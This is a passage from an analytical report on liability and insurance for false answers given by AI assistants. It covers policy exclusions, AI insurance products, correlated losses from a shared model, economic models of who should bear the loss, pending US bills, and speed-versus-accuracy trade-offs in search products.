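Some insurers use wording that makes this defence harder. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an exclusion for claims "in any way involving" actual or alleged use of generative AI by the policyholder. It could exclude claims involving the spell-check, as well as claims that falsely allege the policyholder used AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that there was not yet a leading case on how courts would interpret AI exclusions.

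The ISO endorsements matter little for the flood answers, whatever courts decide about the phrase, because the 76 customers lost insurance money and general liability insurance already seldom covered purely financial loss from bad advice. CG 40 47 would matter much more to the customer with the scalded hand or to the builder. A business whose assistant only discusses prices and refunds could accept the endorsement and lose very little cover.

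### Filings with regulators and policies sold

In most American states, a licensed insurer has to file a new policy form with the state regulator before using it. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed the ISO exclusions or their own equivalents by April 2026.

Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level filing records for generative AI exclusions up to July 31, of which 2,369 were in force. A record in force means that an insurer may use the exclusion form in that state, not that any customer's policy includes it. An insurer could produce 147 records by filing one form for three kinds of policy in 49 states, even if it had not yet added the form to any policy.

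Nobody seems to know how many policies contain the exclusions. RAND has no data on adoption, and Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal he did not know how many insurers were using them. Gallagher reports that the exclusions have started to appear in policies, and a lawyer quoted in *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* expects the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of how common they are. Before the forms were launched, a co-founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. McMullin also expects rapid adoption, but points out that a broad exclusion makes a policy less attractive to businesses that now use AI for nearly everything.

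### Exclusions for bad advice

W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, has a much broader exclusion for E&O, D&O and fiduciary liability policies, the last of which cover people who manage benefits such as staff pensions. Big "I" quotes it as excluding "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone, including the creation of content. According to Insurance Journal, it also excludes claims over a policyholder's own rules on AI or its failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

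This exclusion applies to E&O insurance, the policy most likely to pay for the flood answers. If the home insurer's policy contained it, the home insurer would probably have to pay the whole $2.88 million itself. The exclusion would also affect its directors. Hinton gives the example of investors suing an executive who exaggerated what the company's AI can do.

Leung and colleagues used public documents to compare 55 kinds of AI risk with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They judged that Berkley's wording excluded 39 of the 55 risks and that the ISO forms, which they deliberately read narrowly, excluded three.

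Some insurers that cover architects and engineers have added similar E&O exclusions for drawings, specifications and code made by AI. They justify the exclusions by citing hallucination rates of 20–33% and 58–88%, but these rates come from Stanford research on legal questions and are a poor guide to the risk in an engineering drawing.

A business may also lose cover even if its policy has no clause headed "AI exclusion". Fenwick warns that insurers sometimes narrow a definition or add a question to the application form instead. If the home insurer forgets the assistant on its website and states on the form that it does not use generative AI, its liability insurer may be able to cancel the policy after a claim.

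### Insurance written for AI mistakes

Several companies now sell insurance that names AI as a covered risk, but much of it would not cover losses from a false answer. Coalition's endorsement mainly covers security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including those that use deepfakes. AXA XL's endorsement is for companies that develop their own AI applications, and covers poisoned training data, infringement of rights in that data, and breaches of the EU's AI Act.

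Two main kinds of policy cover false answers. One pays after someone makes a claim against the business, and the other pays when a system performs below an agreed level, whether or not anyone sues.

Armilla designs and sells the first kind of policy for other insurers, which bear the losses. They include Chaucer, which operates at Lloyd's. Armilla launched its AI liability policy in April 2025 and raised the limit to $25 million in January 2026, according to Leung and colleagues. At launch, the policy covered a lawsuit over a mistake only if the system was also performing worse than when Armilla first assessed it, for instance by giving correct answers 85% of the time instead of 95%.

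Under such a condition, the home insurer might recover nothing. An assistant that was 99% accurate at the first assessment could stay 99% accurate all year and still wrongly tell 76 customers that they had flood cover. The policy would protect the home insurer against a drop in accuracy, but not against the mistakes expected from the start.

Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has sold the second kind since 2018 under the name aiSure. A company that sells an AI system guarantees its performance to customers, and Munich Re covers the cost of that guarantee. For example, the integrator could promise that the assistant it built will answer 98% of an agreed set of questions correctly, and agree to pay the home insurer $10,000 for each percentage point below that. If the score fell to 95%, the integrator would owe $30,000 and could recover it from Munich Re.

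Performance cover avoids arguments about negligence, because both sides can read the score. But the $30,000 payment does not depend on what the mistakes cost. The home insurer would receive the same amount whether no customer had suffered a loss or 76 houses had flooded. RAND notes that Munich Re also insures losses from hallucination more directly, including claims by third parties.

AIUC, based in San Francisco, offers up to $50 million in coverage for failures by AI agents. Customers must first be audited against AIUC-1, the company's own standard, which covers areas including security, privacy and reliability. The audit gives AIUC information that a questionnaire would not, and gives customers a reason to fix problems before buying coverage. Because AIUC sells the insurance, it is not a neutral judge of how much businesses need.

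Testudo's policy fits the flood case most closely. According to Big "I", it covers financial loss that a third party suffers because of a misstatement in AI output, along with defamation, injury and property damage. It is intended for businesses that use another company's model, including for customer service. Testudo does not insure developers or firms that customise a model to build a product, so the home insurer might be able to buy the policy while its integrator could not. The policy is "claims-made", which means it covers claims made while it is in force. If a customer sues two years after getting a wrong answer, the policy may therefore not cover the claim unless the home insurer has kept renewing it.

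There is little public evidence of whether any of these policies has paid a claim over a hallucination. Leung and colleagues found eight products that claim to cover hallucinations, more than they found for most other AI risks. However, they generally counted a risk as covered if the product's marketing named it, and they warn that a count based on the contracts would be much lower.

### Why insurers find the risk hard to price

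To set a price, an insurer needs to estimate how often claims will occur and how much they will cost. Insurers have decades of records on burst pipes, but the available data on chatbots mostly describe problems other than wrong answers to customers. RAND found that 150 of 249 lawsuits in a database on generative AI concerned intellectual property or the way developers had trained their models. In a separate database of 713 public incidents, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes. An insurer can't use either database to estimate how often an assistant misstates a refund policy, or how many customers lose money when it does.

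Records of a model's mistakes also go out of date quickly, because a provider may replace the model several times during a one-year policy. If the new version guesses much less often, as GPT-6 Astra did, a premium based on the older model's record could be far too high. An update could also make a model worse at the one task a business uses it for.

The businesses most interested in buying insurance may also be the riskiest to insure, a problem known as adverse selection. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, firms that used generative AI extensively or had already had a serious AI incident tended to report more interest in insurance. If an insurer charges everyone the average price, careful firms may find it too expensive, leaving the insurer with the riskier ones.

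### One model behind a thousand policies

Insurance normally relies on policyholders having losses at different times. If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of a chatbot, and the losses are independent, an average of ten firms claim each year, at an average total cost of $10 million. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1 claims, so the number of claims is rarely far from ten.

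If all 1,000 firms use the same model, and the only danger is a bad update that causes a loss at every firm at once, each firm still has a 1% chance of a loss. But the insurer now has a 1% chance of facing 1,000 claims together.

| | Firms fail independently | Firms fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of a year with no claims | About 0.004% | 99% |
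| Chance that claims exceed $20 million | About 0.15% | 1% |
| Cost if every firm fails | $1 billion, but practically impossible | $1 billion, once in 100 years on average |

An insurer that charges the 1,000 firms a total of $12 million a year would make a modest profit in an average year if their failures were independent. But if one bad update makes them fail together, the insurer would need 83 years of premiums to pay the claims, and that update could come in the first year.

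Real firms are somewhere between the two. They give the same model different instructions and documents, and an update that makes it miss flood exclusions would not affect a bakery. But even a small shared risk matters. If 0.1 percentage points of each firm's 1% risk came from the shared model and the rest from the firm's own mistakes, the average cost would hardly change, but the insurer would have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of owing $1 billion.

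*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a similar problem inside one company, where a badly adjusted AI inspection system passes a whole production run of faulty goods and causes thousands of identical claims. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, whom Leung and colleagues cite, thinks insurers could absorb a very large loss at one client but cannot readily price a single provider's mistake that affects many clients at once.

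An insurer can reduce the problem by limiting how many of its clients use the same model. If the 1,000 firms were split evenly across five models, the worst failure of a single model would cost $200 million instead of $1 billion. But there are only a few leading providers, so an insurer soon runs out of models to spread its clients across. Spreading clients also doesn't protect against what RAND calls a "legal shock", a court ruling that makes a common practice unlawful for every firm, whichever model it uses.

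For the most extreme events, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* presents a scenario, not a forecast, with about $100 billion in direct losses. It compares the possible reaction to the one after the September 11, 2001 attacks, when insurers facing more than $40 billion in claims restricted terrorism cover until governments agreed to share the risk. Anthropic warns in its stock market prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company's insurance also did not fully cover its settlement with authors over pirated books. A deployer should therefore not assume that insurance backs every promise a provider makes.

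### Narrow uses that insurers can test

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think worries about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that silent cover already exists, and predict that express AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did, from small beginnings to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They also want courts and insurers to consider each kind of AI loss separately, because difficulty in insuring one kind need not affect the others.

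Cyber insurance is an encouraging but imperfect precedent for AI insurance. Rosanes notes that when ISO removed cyber risks from general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. RAND found no standalone AI policy on file with state regulators in September 2026. The new AI policies come from the surplus lines market, where insurers have more freedom over wording and prices, but state guarantee funds generally do not pay policyholders if an insurer fails.

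The case for separating risks is stronger. Leung and colleagues judge that hallucination meets all six of their tests of insurability, including independence between losses, while a failure at a major model provider does not. Their judgment about hallucination is reasonable for unrelated mistakes, such as a wrong opening time at one shop and a wrong refund at another. It doesn't hold for hallucinations caused by one faulty update, which belong in the same category as provider failures.

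An insurer can therefore make the risk manageable by covering a narrow use. If the home insurer's assistant only reported the progress of existing claims from a database and passed every other question to staff, a liability insurer could test it on several thousand past enquiries. It could then tie the policy to the tested version, require a new test after each update, and cap yearly payouts. A customer given the wrong date for a repair visit might take a morning off work for nothing, but this would not happen to every customer on the same day.

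Such a policy would be fairly cheap, but the home insurer could probably afford those mistakes without it. Wrong answers about flooding are harder for it to afford and much harder to insure. Customers ask about exclusions in many different ways, a wrong answer can cost $39,500, and a single river flood can lead to 76 claims over the same mistake in one night.

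## Who should bear the loss

When neither a contract nor an insurance policy covers the loss from a false answer, courts decide who bears it, mostly by applying rules they developed for employees, newspapers and machines. Economists and some lawyers instead ask which rule would prevent the most harm for the least money.

### The cheapest way to avoid a loss

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The economist Steven Shavell later used mathematical models to work out how liability rules affect the care people take. Applied to false answers, the argument runs as follows:

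1. The law should minimise the total cost of errors, counting what people spend on preventing them as well as the losses.
2. People and companies take more care if they expect to pay for losses they fail to prevent.
3. For a given error, one party can prevent the loss for less than anyone else could, and for less than the loss itself.
4. Courts or legislators can work out who that party is.
5. If the law puts the loss on somebody else, the parties won't correct this by contract.
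6. So the law should put the loss on the party that can prevent it most cheaply.

Anyone who thinks a misled customer deserves compensation regardless of the effect on incentives will reject the first step. Steps 2 to 5 are factual claims that may hold for some errors but not others.

Suppose a model has learned the wrong deadline for disputing a tax bill, and 1,000 businesses use it. If each business spent $2,000 on finding and blocking the error, they would spend $2 million in total. If the provider could correct the error for $50,000, the provider should bear the loss.

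If the insurer's assistant quotes last year's policy because nobody removed it from the document collection, the insurer should pay. The insurer could have prevented the error in a few minutes, and the provider doesn't know that the document exists.

Sometimes the user is best placed to prevent the loss. Suppose an insurance broker asks the assistant about a client's cover, and it replies that it has not checked the exclusions and links to them. The broker could read them in two minutes, but tells the client she is covered without doing so. If she is not covered, the broker should bear the loss. The same warning would be a weaker reason to blame an ordinary customer, who may not know what an exclusion is.

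### Errors that two companies could prevent

No single party could have avoided the wrong flood answer most cheaply. The search missed the exclusion, and the model then answered confidently from a page about burst pipes. The insurer could have improved the search, and the provider could have trained the model to abstain more often.

Suppose such answers cause $100,000 of losses a year. Better training would cost the provider $40,000 and prevent $60,000 of the losses. A better search would cost the insurer $10,000 and prevent another $25,000. Both are worth doing, but whether each company acts depends on who has to compensate the customers.

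| Who pays for the losses | Provider improves training? | Insurer improves search? | Losses plus precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider pays everything | Yes | No | $80,000 |
| Insurer pays everything | No | Yes | $85,000 |
| Each pays half | No | Yes | $85,000 |
| Provider pays, unless the insurer neglected its search | Yes | Yes | $65,000 |

Splitting the losses equally works poorly because each company pays the full cost of its own precautions but gets only half of the savings. No other fixed split works in this example either. The provider would have to bear at least 67% of the losses for better training to be worth its cost, and the insurer at least 40% for its own precautions to be worth theirs, which adds up to more than 100%.

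The last rule works because the insurer can avoid the whole loss by spending $10,000 on a search, and the provider then bears whatever loss remains. An insurer that neglects its search pays for everything instead of a share, which makes the rule a harsh form of contributory negligence. To apply it, a court would have to know what a reasonable search involves and whether the insurer had one.

### A model of checking and investment

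De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study a case where the provider can make the AI more accurate and the deployer can check its output. Their deployer is an expert, such as a lawyer deciding whether to settle a case or take it to trial. Settling is safe. A trial is worth more to the lawyer but may harm the client. The events happen in this order:

1. Chance determines whether the risky option would turn out badly. Nobody can see the result.
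2. The provider decides how much to spend on accuracy and sets a price.
3. The expert sees the price but not the accuracy, and decides whether to buy.
4. The AI recommends an option. A reliable recommendation is always right, while a hallucinated one is no better than a coin toss.
5. The expert can pay to check the recommendation. A check catches some hallucinations and never raises a false alarm.
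6. The expert chooses. If somebody suffers harm, the liable party compensates them, and the expert's reputation suffers whoever pays.

If the expert is liable, she takes the full harm into account, so she checks whenever a check is worth its cost. But the provider spends nothing on improving accuracy, because customers can't see the improvement and won't pay more for it. If the provider is liable for recommendations that the expert follows, it invests in accuracy to reduce the compensation it expects to pay, but the expert then has less reason to check.

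The following numbers are hypothetical and use the values behind one of the paper's charts, read as thousands of dollars. The risky option is worth $4,000 to the expert. It turns out badly 30% of the time, and when it does, it causes $20,000 of harm to someone else and $4,000 of damage to her reputation. A check costs $200 and catches 80% of hallucinations. Accuracy is the share of recommendations that are reliable.

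| | Starting accuracy 50% | Starting accuracy 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy if the expert is liable | 50% | 80% |
| Final accuracy if the provider is liable | 63% | 89% |
| Harmful outcomes per 1,000 decisions, expert liable | 15 | 6 |
| Harmful outcomes per 1,000 decisions, provider liable | 55 | 16 |
| Net value per decision, expert liable | $1,120 | $2,044 |
| Net value per decision, provider liable | $987 | $2,189 |

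The figure of 15 harmful outcomes comes from multiplying four probabilities: that the risky option is bad (30%), that the AI hallucinates (50%), that the coin toss selects the risky option (50%), and that the check misses the hallucination (20%). The result is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.015, or 15 in 1,000. When the provider is liable, the expert does not check at all, so harm is more common even though the AI is more accurate.

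Expert liability is better at a starting accuracy of 50%, and provider liability is better above about 65%. At 80%, provider liability produces nearly three times as many harmful outcomes but still has the higher net value, because the expert saves the cost of checking and no longer rejects hallucinated recommendations that happen to be right. The calculation assumes that victims are fully compensated, which is more plausible for a lost refund than for a permanent injury.

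De Chiara and colleagues prove that for high-risk choices, meaning those not worth making without advice, expert liability can be better than provider liability only if it leads the expert to check and the AI's starting accuracy is in a middle range. Below that range, nobody follows the AI's risky recommendations. Above it, nobody checks under either rule, so provider liability is better because it encourages investment. The best rule may therefore change as the technology improves. For low-risk choices, provider liability is always better.

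Concern for her reputation can make an expert careful even when the provider pays for losses. In the illustration, she still follows every favourable recommendation, because the average damage to her reputation, $1,200, is less than the $4,000 she gains. If a bad outcome did more than $13,333 of damage to her reputation, she would have reason to be careful whoever paid. She might then check more than is worthwhile, or avoid risks worth taking. Skilled checking can also make the AI worse, because it weakens the provider's incentive to prevent hallucinations. If experts catch 80% of them, a liable provider saves only a fifth as much by preventing one as it would if nobody checked.

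The paper also considers making experts liable unless they checked the output, in which case the provider pays. This encourages checking and still leaves the provider liable in some cases, but some experts would check only to shift the liability. Experts would also have to prove that they had checked, and perhaps what they had found.

The argument for provider liability depends mainly on customers being unable to tell how accurate a system is. If they could, the provider could charge more for a more accurate system, and expert liability would produce the best result. Public benchmarks make accuracy partly visible, but they don't show an insurer how a model will handle the insurer's policies. The mathematical model also has only one provider. Real providers compete, and OpenAI's models guessed much less often in late 2026 than earlier that year, although the company had won the best-known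 lawsuit over a false answer.

Two further assumptions limit how far the paper applies to the flood case. It assumes that all errors come from the AI, so its results do not cover errors caused by an insurer's outdated documents. It also assumes that an expert has time to check the AI's output, but nobody reviews answers in live chat. Where checking is impractical, making the deployer liable loses its only advantage in the paper's model.

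### Why contracts may not fix the problem

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would agree on the cheapest precautions whoever was legally liable. Suppose the insurer has to pay for every false answer about floods. Better training would save it $60,000 a year and cost the provider $40,000. The insurer could pay the provider $50,000 for the training, and each would be $10,000 better off.

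Such a deal covers only losses that one of the two companies would otherwise have to pay. If a builder loses $30,000 of work because the assistant wrongly called him bankrupt, but he can't prove that anyone was at fault, neither company owes him anything. The companies then gain nothing by preventing the error, and the builder had no part in their negotiations.

Customers' weak bargaining power also matters, though less directly than people often suppose. Even a powerful provider could profit by selling an accuracy warranty for more than it costs to honour. But a bakery that pays $600 a year for the service will not hire a lawyer to work out what the warranty is worth. If the provider charged everyone the same price for the warranty, the buyers would tend to be the businesses with the riskiest uses.

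De Chiara and colleagues add that a contract can't depend on whether the deployer checked an answer unless someone can prove it later, and that companies often can't contract out of product liability law. They also assume that both sides can pay, but an integrator with $200,000 in assets has little reason to care whether a mistake costs $1 million or $3 million. The paper cites Hay and Spier (2005), who found that making manufacturers pay the part of a loss that users cannot cover may be desirable.

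### Strict liability for providers

These gaps are one reason to make providers strictly liable. Only the provider can change a hosted model, and it knows more than its customers about how the model fails. It can also spread the cost of losses across its customers. If one in 500 customers each year had a loss like the insurer's $3 million, the provider could cover it by charging each customer $6,000 more, which is 5% of a $120,000 contract.

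Strict liability would also affect how widely a provider sells its model. Under negligence, a careful provider pays nothing for the errors that remain, so it may sell the model for uses where those errors do more harm than the model does good. Shavell emphasised this difference in his work on accidents.

Even if providers don't control what customers do with a model, they can charge more for risky uses, require tests, or refuse to serve some customers. They already set conditions for legal, medical and financial uses. A uniform price increase would make a bakery that asks for slogans subsidise an insurer that takes a bigger risk by asking about policy exclusions. A liability rule could also excuse the provider when the deployer's own documents caused the error.

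A harder objection is that providers do not receive all the benefits of their products. Suppose a free health assistant earns its provider one cent per conversation, saves the average user ten cents' worth of time, and causes two cents of harm. The assistant does more good than harm, but a strictly liable provider would lose a cent on each conversation and might withdraw the assistant. The provider could charge users two cents, and most would still gain. But charging won't work if collecting the payment costs more than two cents, or if the people who most need health advice can't pay.

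The law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts will impose strict liability under current law, but he told Axios that negligence liability can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Claimants would have a harder task than under strict liability, especially while standards for reasonable precautions are still emerging.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that hosts and deployers should share it when their choices contribute to the harm. She adds that courts don't always need to examine how a system works internally. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. One false sentence from a language model is weaker evidence of fault, because even a carefully built model generates some false sentences.

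Lior's division suits the flood case better than a rule that puts every loss on the provider. The case for strict provider liability is strongest when the model misstates a correct page it was given, because the deployer has already done its part. Applying strict liability there would still require logs that show what the model received.

### Models that anyone can download

The case for provider liability is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The maker may not know that the insurer uses its model, and may have no contract with the insurer or income from it. The maker can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

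Before release, the maker is still the party that can most cheaply train the model to abstain from answering. After release, control passes to whoever runs the model. A cloud host that runs it for 1,000 customers can replace a faulty version once for all of them. An insurer that runs it on its own machines and retrains it on old claims letters controls everything except the original training.

Strict liability could persuade makers to stop giving models away, and small deployers would lose a cheap alternative. A complete exemption could let a company avoid liability by publishing a model's weights for free while earning money from hosting the same model. The EU's product liability directive exempts free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A maker could also remain liable for carelessness in training and testing, but not for changes that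 others make later.

### Bills that would move the loss

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would move much of the loss to developers. They would be strictly liable for harm from a defective and unreasonably dangerous AI system, however careful they had been and even if they had no contract with the claimant. Harm includes financial and reputational injury, so the flood customer could claim for her purely economic loss. She would still have to show that a mistake about insurance made the system unreasonably dangerous.

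Under the bill, a deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, the court would have to release the deployer on request once a solvent developer was part of the lawsuit. That could be too lenient on the insurer when its own outdated document caused the error. But the bill defines a developer to include anyone who designs or owns an AI system, so the insurer might count as the developer of its assistant.

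Under the bill, if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would be liable to the same extent as the developer. A business that builds on a free model from a foreign company could therefore take on the developer's full liability, which is a good reason to choose a supplier that an American court can reach. Contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, and courts would have to decide whether a cap of twelve months' fees is unreasonable. The bill mentions harm to businesses, but the only claimants it lists are attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, so a company might not be able to sue.

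Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* quotes Hawley comparing AI to a defective toy car. If such a car injures a child, the parents can sue its maker. PolicyRisk also lists Peter Welch and Angus King as cosponsors. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, supports the bill in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that the bill would apply to harm that occurred before its enactment, which may be unfair to defendants.

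Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposes the opposite in the RISE Act. It would give developers immunity from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish information about how the systems work and fail. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, making the expert liable works best when she can see how accurate the AI is, so the publication requirement could make the immunity less harmful. On August 3, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed both bills as only introduced.

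Other proposals are at an early stage. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn has released a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act (Manatt, *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, 2026). According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, the draft would also expose developers to negligence, strict liability and warranty claims. If the developer and deployer both contributed to a loss, the claimant could collect the whole amount from either.

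In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). That bill would not help someone who relied on a false answer.

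State legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting liability for AI. In 2025 a Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the AI, while a California bill would have given developers a defence if an approved private body had certified their models. A New York bill would have stopped businesses from disclaiming liability for financial losses caused by their chatbots' misleading answers. None of the three became law that year.

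The Trump administration is less interested in new rules. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, want to hold developers responsible under existing liability law. She also notes that few precedents settle whether the developer or the deployer pays.

Congress could also change what the states may do. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were debating a duty of care for AI developers in September 2026. Under it, the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws. Depending on its wording,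 the override could cover California's ban on blaming the AI but leave ordinary negligence claims alone.

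## Speed and accuracy in search and other core products

A business that expects to pay for wrong answers can have its model reason for longer, search more documents and check its text before anyone sees it. These steps take time, and people expect a search engine or voice assistant to reply almost at once. These limits slowed but did not prevent the arrival of generated answers in Google Search, Alexa and Siri, and they still shape how such products work. Google's chief executive said in a speech, *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), that AI Overviews had an audience of more than 2.5 billion people a month.

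### Where the seconds go

Latency is the time between a user's request and the system's response. When a customer asks the insurer's assistant a question, it first travels over the network and may wait in a queue until one of the provider's machines is free. The insurer's software retrieves documents, and the model reads the whole prompt, meaning the instructions, the documents and the question. The model then generates its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Some models first generate reasoning tokens that the user doesn't see. Finally, software may check the finished text. The total is

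latency = network + queue + retrieval + P/r + (H + V)/g + checks

where P is the number of tokens in the prompt and r is how many the model reads per second. H is the number of hidden reasoning tokens, V is the number of visible ones, and g is how many tokens the model generates per second. Reading is much faster than generating, because a model can process a whole prompt at once but has to finish each new token before it starts the next.

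At 150 tokens a second, an answer of 300 tokens (roughly 225 words) takes 2 seconds to generate. Generating 5,000 hidden reasoning tokens first adds about 33 seconds. Pichai said in May 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Flash generated tokens four times as fast as other leading models, so the table also includes a speed of 600 tokens a second. The times in the table are based on assumed values of 1 second for everything before generation and 1.5 seconds for a check.

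| | First word appears | Answer complete | Answer complete and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 tokens a second, no reasoning | 1 s | 3 s | 4.5 s |
| 150 tokens a second, 5,000 reasoning tokens | 34.3 s | 36.3 s | 37.8 s |
| 600 tokens a second, no reasoning | 1 s | 1.5 s | 3 s |
| 600 tokens a second, 5,000 reasoning tokens | 9.3 s | 9.8 s | 11.3 s |

The first column assumes streaming, where each word is shown as soon as the model generates it. Streaming makes a 3-second answer feel like a 1-second one, but it hardly helps when the model reasons before answering. A buyer who reads that a model "responds in one second" needs to know whether that is the time to the first word or to the whole answer.

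Typical delays also don't show how long the slowest calls take. Suppose 99% of calls to a model finish within 3 seconds, but 1% take 20 seconds because the provider's machines are busy. If the insurer gets 20,000 questions a year and each needs one call, 200 customers will have a long wait. If each needs five calls in sequence, the chance that at least one is slow rises to 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, and about 980 customers will have a long wait.

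### How long people will wait

Google measured how delays affected the number of searches people made long before it used language models in search. *Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) describes experiments in which the company slowed some users' results for four or six weeks. An extra 50 milliseconds had no measurable effect. An extra 100 milliseconds reduced daily searches per user by 0.2%, and an extra 400 milliseconds reduced them by 0.59%.

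The longest delay reduced searches by 0.44% in the first three weeks and by 0.74% in the last three. After Google removed the delay, the same people still searched 0.21% less than the control group over the next five weeks.

These are small effects of very short delays, so we can't use them to predict the effect of a 34-second wait. Brutlag also assumes that people who search more are more satisfied, other things being equal. That makes sense when only the speed changes, but a good generated answer can replace three searches, so a fall in searches after adding generated answers could be a good sign.

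More recent evidence suggests that people's patience depends on the question. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had stopped automatically sending free ChatGPT users' harder questions to slower reasoning models. The practice had reduced daily use, according to a person familiar with the matter. But Google's conversational search, AI Mode, had passed 1 billion monthly users by May 2026. Its queries are about three times as long as traditional ones, according to Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. People who type long questions probably expect to wait a few seconds for an answer. Neither piece of evidence comes from a published experiment that changed only the delay, so both are much weaker than Google's results from 2009.

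Google still treats speed as a priority. In its *Q1 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), it reported reducing Search latency by more than 35% over five years while adding AI features. It didn't say whether latency here means the time until the links appear or until an overview is complete.

### Why checking and streaming conflict

Retrieval is usually worth the extra time. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without search, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article. The AI company Oumi found that overviews based on Gemini 3, which use search, were wrong 9% of the time. The two tests were not identical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that search improves accuracy a great deal.

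The benefit of reasoning is less certain. It can help a model detect that a page on burst pipes doesn't answer a question about rivers. But Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, mentions observations that models that reason before answering hallucinate more often, and suggests this may have affected Google's overviews.

Software that compares an answer with its sources works best on the finished text, but streaming shows the text as it is generated. In the first row of the table, a customer could read "Yes, flood damage is covered" just after 1 second, while the check would finish at 4.5 seconds. By the time the insurer could withdraw the answer, the customer might already have closed the window. If the assistant had called a builder bankrupt, withdrawing the sentence would not undo its publication to her.

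The insurer could instead check each sentence before showing it. If a sentence has 25 tokens and a short check takes 0.3 seconds, the first sentence would appear after about 1.5 seconds, which most customers would accept. But a sentence can pass the check and still mislead customers until they read the exception in the next one. A safer design would show the relevant policy clause first, copied word for word from the document, and put the model's explanation below it.

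Asking the model the same question ten times and comparing the answers also takes longer than asking once, even if the insurer sends all ten requests together, because it has to wait for the slowest. If each request has a 1% chance of being slow, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one of them is.

### Ways to answer faster

Caching means storing an answer and reusing it when someone asks the same question. For common questions, this can be faster and safer than generating a new answer, because retrieving a stored answer takes almost no time and staff can check it in advance. The insurer could have a lawyer approve answers to its 200 most frequent general questions. But it must not reuse one customer's answer about flood cover for another customer whose policy is different.

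Stored answers also go out of date. In 2025, a Toronto data analyst asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI Overview replied that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a news article about it. The Star does not explain the cause, but an old cached answer would produce this kind of error.

A provider can also cache the model's processing of instructions and documents that it sends repeatedly. This shortens the model's reading time without changing the answer, as long as the documents are up to date.

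Smaller models generate tokens faster because each token needs less computation. They tend to store fewer rare facts and make more mistakes on complicated documents, though retrieval partly makes up for the missing facts. In September 2026 Google began using Gemini 3.8 Flash, from its line of faster and cheaper models, in AI Mode, according to a headline in Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026).

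Routing sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower, stronger model. If 80% of questions take 3 seconds and 20% take 36.3 seconds, the average is 9.7 seconds, although each customer waits either 3 or 36.3 seconds. The router can misclassify a question. "Am I covered if the river gets in?" is short, but the answer depends on an exclusion many pages into the policy. A router that estimated difficulty from length would send it to the fast model.

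Speculative decoding speeds up a large model without changing what it is likely to write. A small model proposes, say, the next four tokens, and the large model checks all four together in about the time it needs to generate one. It keeps the proposals up to the first one it rejects and then adds a token of its own. If each proposal has an 80% chance of passing, the average number of tokens per step is

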